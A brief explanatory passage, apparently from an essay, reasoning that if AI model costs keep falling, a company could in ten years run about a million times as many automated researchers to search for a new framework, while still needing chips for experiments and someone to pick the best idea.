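If models stopped getting more capable but their costs kept falling at that rate, in ten years a company could run about a million times as many automated researchers for the same money and have them search for a new framework. The researchers would also need chips for their experiments, and someone would have to recognize the best idea among millions of failed ones.
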